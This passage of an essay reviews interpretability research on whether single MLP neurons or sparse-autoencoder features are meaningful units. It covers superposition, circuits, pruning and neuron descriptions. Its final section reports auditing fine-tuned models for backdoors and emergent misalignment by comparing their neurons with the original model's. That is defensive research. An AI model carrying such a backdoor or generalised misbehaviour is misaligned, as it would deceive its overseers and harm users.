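The solution is F = 262,144, because this number is 2¹⁸ and 18 × 262,144 = 4,718,592. That is about 85 facts for each of the layer's 3,072 neurons. At a quarter of a bit per parameter, the layer could still hold about 73,000 facts, or 24 per neuron. The real number is uncertain, because BERT's MLPs have no gates and also do much besides recalling facts. But a layer with a separate neuron for each fact could store only 3,072 facts, leaving most of its capacity unused. Training to predict text should therefore tend to spread facts over shared neurons, as Shone and Dunlap found.

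In the experiments, the best of the constructions behind the theorem needed up to three times as many parameters as a trained MLP to store the same number of facts.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) went further and replaced all the facts at once. It built small transformers in which one MLP held a table of books and their authors, then replaced that MLP with one holding a different table. The transformers could use the new facts, and their average prediction error on the other words, such as "the" and "of", rose by only about 3%. In these models, the MLP stores the facts, and replacing it is enough to change them. But the researchers had put the facts in a separate MLP to begin with. In an ordinary language model, the same MLPs also help with grammar, language and tone, and there is no separate table to remove.

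## Whether single neurons are meaningful units

If recalling one fact takes dozens of neurons, and those neurons also help with other facts, a single neuron may not mean much on its own. Many of the experiments on emotion, negation, truthfulness and language picked out neurons for a particular role and switched them off, an approach that assumes single neurons are meaningful. Around 2023, other researchers moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders. In 2026, several groups argued that this move had been premature.

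### The argument against neurons

One argument against treating single neurons as meaningful units is that many of them fire on inputs with nothing obvious in common. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping sets of neurons. Researchers then can't read a feature from any single neuron and have to extract it with an SAE or a transcoder.

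The geometry does allow this. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d, ignoring the sign, which is 1/64 when d is 4,096. If k other features are active with strength 1, reading one feature with a dot product picks up noise of about

√(k/d)

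Against a signal of 1, the noise is about 0.16 with 100 active features and grows as large as the signal with 4,096. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. Suppose a model has two features and two neurons. Feature A sets the neurons to (1, 1) and feature B sets them to (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features and the two directions are at right angles. The post also mentions features that a model represents nonlinearly, which no set of directions would capture.

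The structure of an MLP also gives a reason to expect some features to line up with neurons. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would change what the MLP computes. This gives the MLP preferred axes, which the residual stream lacks. Training can align features with these axes but doesn't have to. In 2022, Anthropic tried to encourage this alignment. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, the activation function in *Softmax Linear Units* increased the share of neurons that seemed to match concepts people can understand.

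### 512 neurons and 4,096 features

The study that did most to establish SAEs was *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, also in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They took a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and trained SAEs on its activations from 8 billion data points. For a vector of activations x, an SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

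x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + … + f_m d_m

where f_j is the activation of feature j, d_j is its direction, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + … + f_m)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises large activations, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time.

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) analyses 4,096 features in detail. They separate properties such as DNA sequences, legal language, web requests, Hebrew text and nutrition statements, most of which the paper reports are invisible in the activations of individual neurons. In a blinded comparison, a human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) recounts that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater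 could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in the same period found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

This is good evidence that the learned features were easier to understand than that model's neurons. It does not show that the model has 4,096 features, because the researchers chose that number. They also trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. If a shortage of neurons causes the mixing, a model with only 512 neurons is close to the worst case.

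The view behind the study is still current at Anthropic. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes each neuron's activation as contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context.

### What learned features cost

An SAE replaces the model's activations with an approximation, and nobody knows what is in the part it leaves out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the damage by how much less training compute would make a model equally bad at prediction. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream was usually equivalent to cutting training compute to less than a tenth or a hundredth. Tracing a circuit would require SAEs at several layers, which could make this worse. In the replies, Leo Gao broadly agreed with measuring SAEs this way, while Neel Nanda cautioned that the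 conversion to compute is difficult. The estimate is two years old, and newer SAEs may do better.

A second drawback is that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and there is no obvious size at which to stop.

Another problem for general features is absorption, which results from the penalty on activations. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and a text about dogs contains both. An SAE with one feature for each direction has two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If its "dog" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, a single activation of √2 represents the same text, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "dog" feature that includes the animal part, and the "animal" feature then fires on rarer animals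 but not on dogs.

Absorption matters a great deal for general features. An SAE feature for negative sentiment could fail to activate on the most common negative words because those words have their own features, even if the model represents all negative words in the same way. The feature would then fail the sensitivity test because of how the SAE was trained, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the failure to the model.

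Even with perfect features, some connections in the weights would be misleading. Turner and colleagues note that features have to communicate through the residual stream, where their directions overlap, so two features that never occur together can appear strongly connected in the weights. They call a connection an interference weight if it is useless or harmful to the model. Neurons write to the same stream, so using neurons as the units instead would not avoid this problem.

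The warning in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* about plausible findings in random networks covers SAEs as well as probes.

### Circuits of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues say some earlier comparisons used the wrong baseline. Researchers tracing circuits (the few components responsible for some behaviour) had compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output rather than with its neurons. Each neuron's output vector is spread across those coordinates, so a single active neuron in Llama 3.1 8B can look like 4,096 active coordinates.

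Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP instead. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, with prompts like "The athlete that the managers", which should continue with "like", paired with "The athlete that the manager", which should continue with "likes". For each of four sentence patterns, they chose a circuit using 300 pairs and tested it on 40 others. They set everything outside the circuit C to its average activation, and measured m(C), the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. The score is

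faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every unit ablated. A circuit that does the whole job by itself scores 1. They also ablated the circuit and kept the rest, in which case the same formula should give 0. Without this second test, a circuit could look sufficient although other parts of the model do the same job.

Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. The remaining gap came from the way of choosing neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a neuron's effect over many intermediate activations and can be noisy. The researchers replaced it with a method called RelP, which scores a neuron by

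(a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

where a and a′ are its activations on the two prompts of a pair. To compute the slope, RelP treats the model as linear around the current input. In a neuron with the activation z σ(z), for example, it holds σ(z) fixed. With this method, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests. That is less than 0.05% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and about as few units as an SAE needs.

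The result removes one reason for preferring SAEs, at least on this task. It is weaker evidence about whether the 200 neurons are understandable, and choosing between "like" and "likes" is a very simple behaviour.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

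One neuron in the "say a capital" group, in layer 23, had a consistent effect across the researchers' 50 questions. Changing its activation made the model answer most of them with the state instead of the capital. This is strong evidence that single neurons can have a definite role. However, the circuit diagram is tidy partly because the researchers left out more than 90% of the neurons that the method had selected. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to follow.

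### Removing the weakest activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, asked how many neurons a model needs for text in general. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In every layer and at every token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

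They call this effect modest. Bushnaq's method for SAEs, which converts a rise in loss into an equivalent cut in training compute, gives a rough idea of its size. If the loss started at 2.0, which is only a guess, it rose by 0.058. On the published Chinchilla curve relating loss to compute, that is like cutting the training compute to about a third. The curve may not fit this model well, but a threefold cut would still be far smaller than the tenfold to hundredfold cuts for a single SAE, even though the neuron experiment intervened in all layers at once.

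The 92.2% figure excludes each layer's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router chooses and which the experiment left unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that when the shared experts' neurons were counted, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

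inneratom-ai then repeated the test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them. The table shows how many neurons a model has to keep at each token if its loss may rise by 2.9%.

| Model family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 → 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 → 187,000 | 6.1 times |
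| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 → 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 → 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are compatible with the 200-neuron circuit that Arora and colleagues described. Their circuit had to preserve only the model's preference for one verb over another, and they left the other neurons at their average values. Here the model had to predict every token of ordinary text with the other neurons set to zero. A small set of neurons may therefore explain one decision, even though a full account of a single prediction in a large model would have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons.

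Experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends there, so the texts that activate it have already been sorted. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Goodfire's model may differ because its choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

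### From what activates a neuron to what it adds

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because computer security and the Bible have little in common. Shone and Dunlap use this example to argue that earlier work judged neurons too much by their inputs.

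This gated neuron has a negative activation when its gate is open, so it subtracts its output vector. Subtracting that vector promotes "John". Someone who looked only at the texts with the highest positive activations would miss this effect.

The automated description of the neuron doesn't mention "John" either. It comes from a collection in which a language model proposed 20 descriptions for each neuron. A second model tried to predict the neuron's activations from each description, and the collection kept the one that gave the best predictions. A description can do well on this test without describing the neuron's output.

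To read output vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced. The logit lens compares a vector directly with the unembedding, as if the later layers did nothing to it. The J-lens first multiplies the vector by a matrix J that estimates, on average, how a small change at that layer affects the end of the network. For a neuron with output vector v, the score of word w is then roughly

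e_w · (J v)

where e_w is the unembedding vector of w. The average can be poor. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions add a lot of noise to it, and built an improved version that mostly discards them.

With this tool, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This weakens the objection from polysemanticity considerably, but it does not show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron could add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, and neither case would count as adding two concepts at once. The J-lens also expresses everything in words, and a neuron whose output matters only to later neurons, such as one that signals a negation, may add nothing that corresponds to a word.

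They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which they tested partly by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. This suggests that, for most of the network, researchers don't need a separate dictionary for each layer, as they would if a vector meant "John" in layer 28 and something else in layer 15.

For general features of a text, though, the inputs that activate a neuron still matter. Researchers were interested in the French and German neurons because of the texts that activate them. A neuron that adds the word "John" near the end of the network has a clear output, but it is not a neuron for religion or hacking, and its output doesn't explain why it activates in two such different contexts.

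Learned features have the same weakness when researchers judge them by their descriptions. In another study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when reversed. One prompt asked for the colour of a sapphire. All three candidate features seemed related to blue, judging by the words they promote, but neither the top examples nor the later effects of one feature were specific to blue.

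A fixed output vector does not guarantee a fixed effect either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task and together steer towards an unrelated third. He optimised the vectors to do this, so ordinary neurons may never behave this way. Still, a list of the words a neuron promotes is only a prediction of what the neuron does, and an experiment has to confirm it.

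### Whether neurons need superposition

Cammarata goes furthest in this debate, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation from the start. He worked on some of the image studies that first suggested superposition. One of them seemed to show a network spreading a "car" feature over unrelated neurons that detect dogs, so that later neurons could recover it. He re-examined that circuit and found that no later neuron reads the combination.

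He proposes that neurons become mixed by gradually adding related patterns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic, but each step is reasonable. In his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately, about 90% of these halves had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and he did not yet understand 2% to 4%.

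The percentages are rough, as Cammarata stresses, because they depend on how many weak activations the reader includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one reader might call a single theme and another might call three. In the blind reading by Ye and colleagues, by contrast, the reader couldn't make sense of 36 out of 50 neurons in the smaller and older Gemma-2-2B. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

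His evidence from image models is more systematic. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early Google network, were interpretable. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% were interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than to unrelated things, as superposition predicts they would.

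That is a problem for the theory if it also holds for language models. A small network that represents only general categories would even help anyone looking for superordinate features. But images and text may differ, and neurons are not so easy to interpret in all image networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, neurons explain the network less completely and less clearly than principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so it may have the kind of architectural problem that Cammarata describes.

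Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much noise. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

She also argues that the residual stream needs compression more than MLP activations do, and the sizes support this. Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 MLP neurons, all of which write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is roughly 112 output vectors per dimension, so the vectors have to overlap. The activations inside an MLP have no such bottleneck. This difference would also explain why circuits of activations are so much smaller than circuits of outputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to hold five features in two dimensions, but its narrow layer had no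 nonlinearity, so it resembles the residual stream more than an MLP.

Another of Linsefors's reasons is that VPD, a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into parts, found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs computed many more features than they have neurons, we would expect more parts than neurons. However, this inference depends on VPD separating all the parts, which it may fail to do.

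### How well descriptions predict a neuron

A description of a neuron is most useful if it predicts what the neuron will do on new text. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a model given only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy.

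Random text is an easy test of a neuron's description. If a neuron responds to French contracts, the description "French" would pass against random English web pages, although it would be wrong about French novels. A better test would compare passages that activate the neuron with similar passages that don't.

Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of activating and random passages is also a poor guide to how well a description works on ordinary text, where most passages do not activate a given neuron. Suppose one passage in 100 activates the neuron, and the description correctly classifies 95% of active passages and 95% of inactive ones. Among 10,000 passages, it would pick out 95 of the 100 active ones but also 495 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so only 16% of its picks would be right.

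The other tests are stricter. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with values that a model predicted token by token from the description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo at best. The descriptions also made it possible to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This suggests that the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons, though it does not test how the neurons behave at ordinary activation strengths.

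All of these results depend on the texts used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what was in Goodfire's collection and proposes harder material, including nonsense, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Developers often want interpretability to help them anticipate behaviour nobody has seen. For that purpose, an explanation should tell them more than they could learn by reading the prompt. Nobody has yet tested the descriptions this way. Even naming every neuron would not explain how thousands of them together produce a lie or a plan.

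Goodfire has a commercial interest in concluding that models are easier to understand than people thought. But Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford, and Shone and Dunlap in Anthropic's fellowship programme, used a different model and reached conclusions similar to Goodfire's central claim. Only Goodfire has reported the 90% and 95% figures.

### Parts of neurons and groups of neurons

Several methods keep the neuron as the unit of analysis but allow it more than one meaning. The simplest is to divide its activations by strength and sign. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They grouped each neuron's activations in these extremes into modes, based on the circuits of earlier components that drive the neuron and later ones that use its output. Most neurons had either a single mode or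 one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Avrahamy and colleagues divide a neuron by vocabulary instead. Their method, which found the word groups behind their neuron descriptions, looks for directions near the neuron's weight vector that have high kurtosis. If z_i is the score a direction gives to word i, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, then

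kurtosis = average of ((z_i − μ) / s)⁴

High kurtosis means that a direction's effect is concentrated on a few words. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a direction that promotes a single word has a kurtosis of almost 1,000, while one that promotes half the words and suppresses the other half by the same amount has a kurtosis of 1.

To test the directions, the researchers had a language model write texts that matched each direction's description, then checked whether the texts activated the neuron more than unrelated ones did. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1, 71% of the directions passed, compared with 49% for the better of two methods based on SAE features and 25% for a random baseline. In layer 4 of Gemma 2, 46% passed. The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs, because the researchers decomposed the neuron's weights with features that were trained on the residual stream.

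Other researchers combine neurons instead of dividing them. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) collect the MLP's activations on many tokens in a matrix A and approximate it as

A ≈ Z Y

Each column of Z is a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and Y, which has no negative entries, records how strongly each group is present at each token. Like an SAE, the method yields a limited set of features, but each is explicitly a combination of the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues consider the method compatible with theirs and list grouping neurons among the main unsolved problems. The method may suit general properties especially well, since tone and language both seem to involve many neurons at once.

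### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Whatever the right unit is, neurons have a practical advantage over trained tools because they are already in the model. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons without labelled examples. A Claude agent or a similarity search picked them based on their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the words they promote.

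The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is roughly what we would expect, because a classifier can combine information from the whole vector and learn the test's exact definition of "harmful".

The neurons' output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did. This does not show that the model normally uses those neurons for the behaviour, and the same limit applies to the toxic vectors in GPT-2.

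Shone and Dunlap also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further, by comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Their cases included backdoors, where a trigger sets off the behaviour, and emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. In these models the further training mostly reused functions the neurons already had. The neurons can be compared one by one even if an SAE trained on the original model does not fit the changed one.
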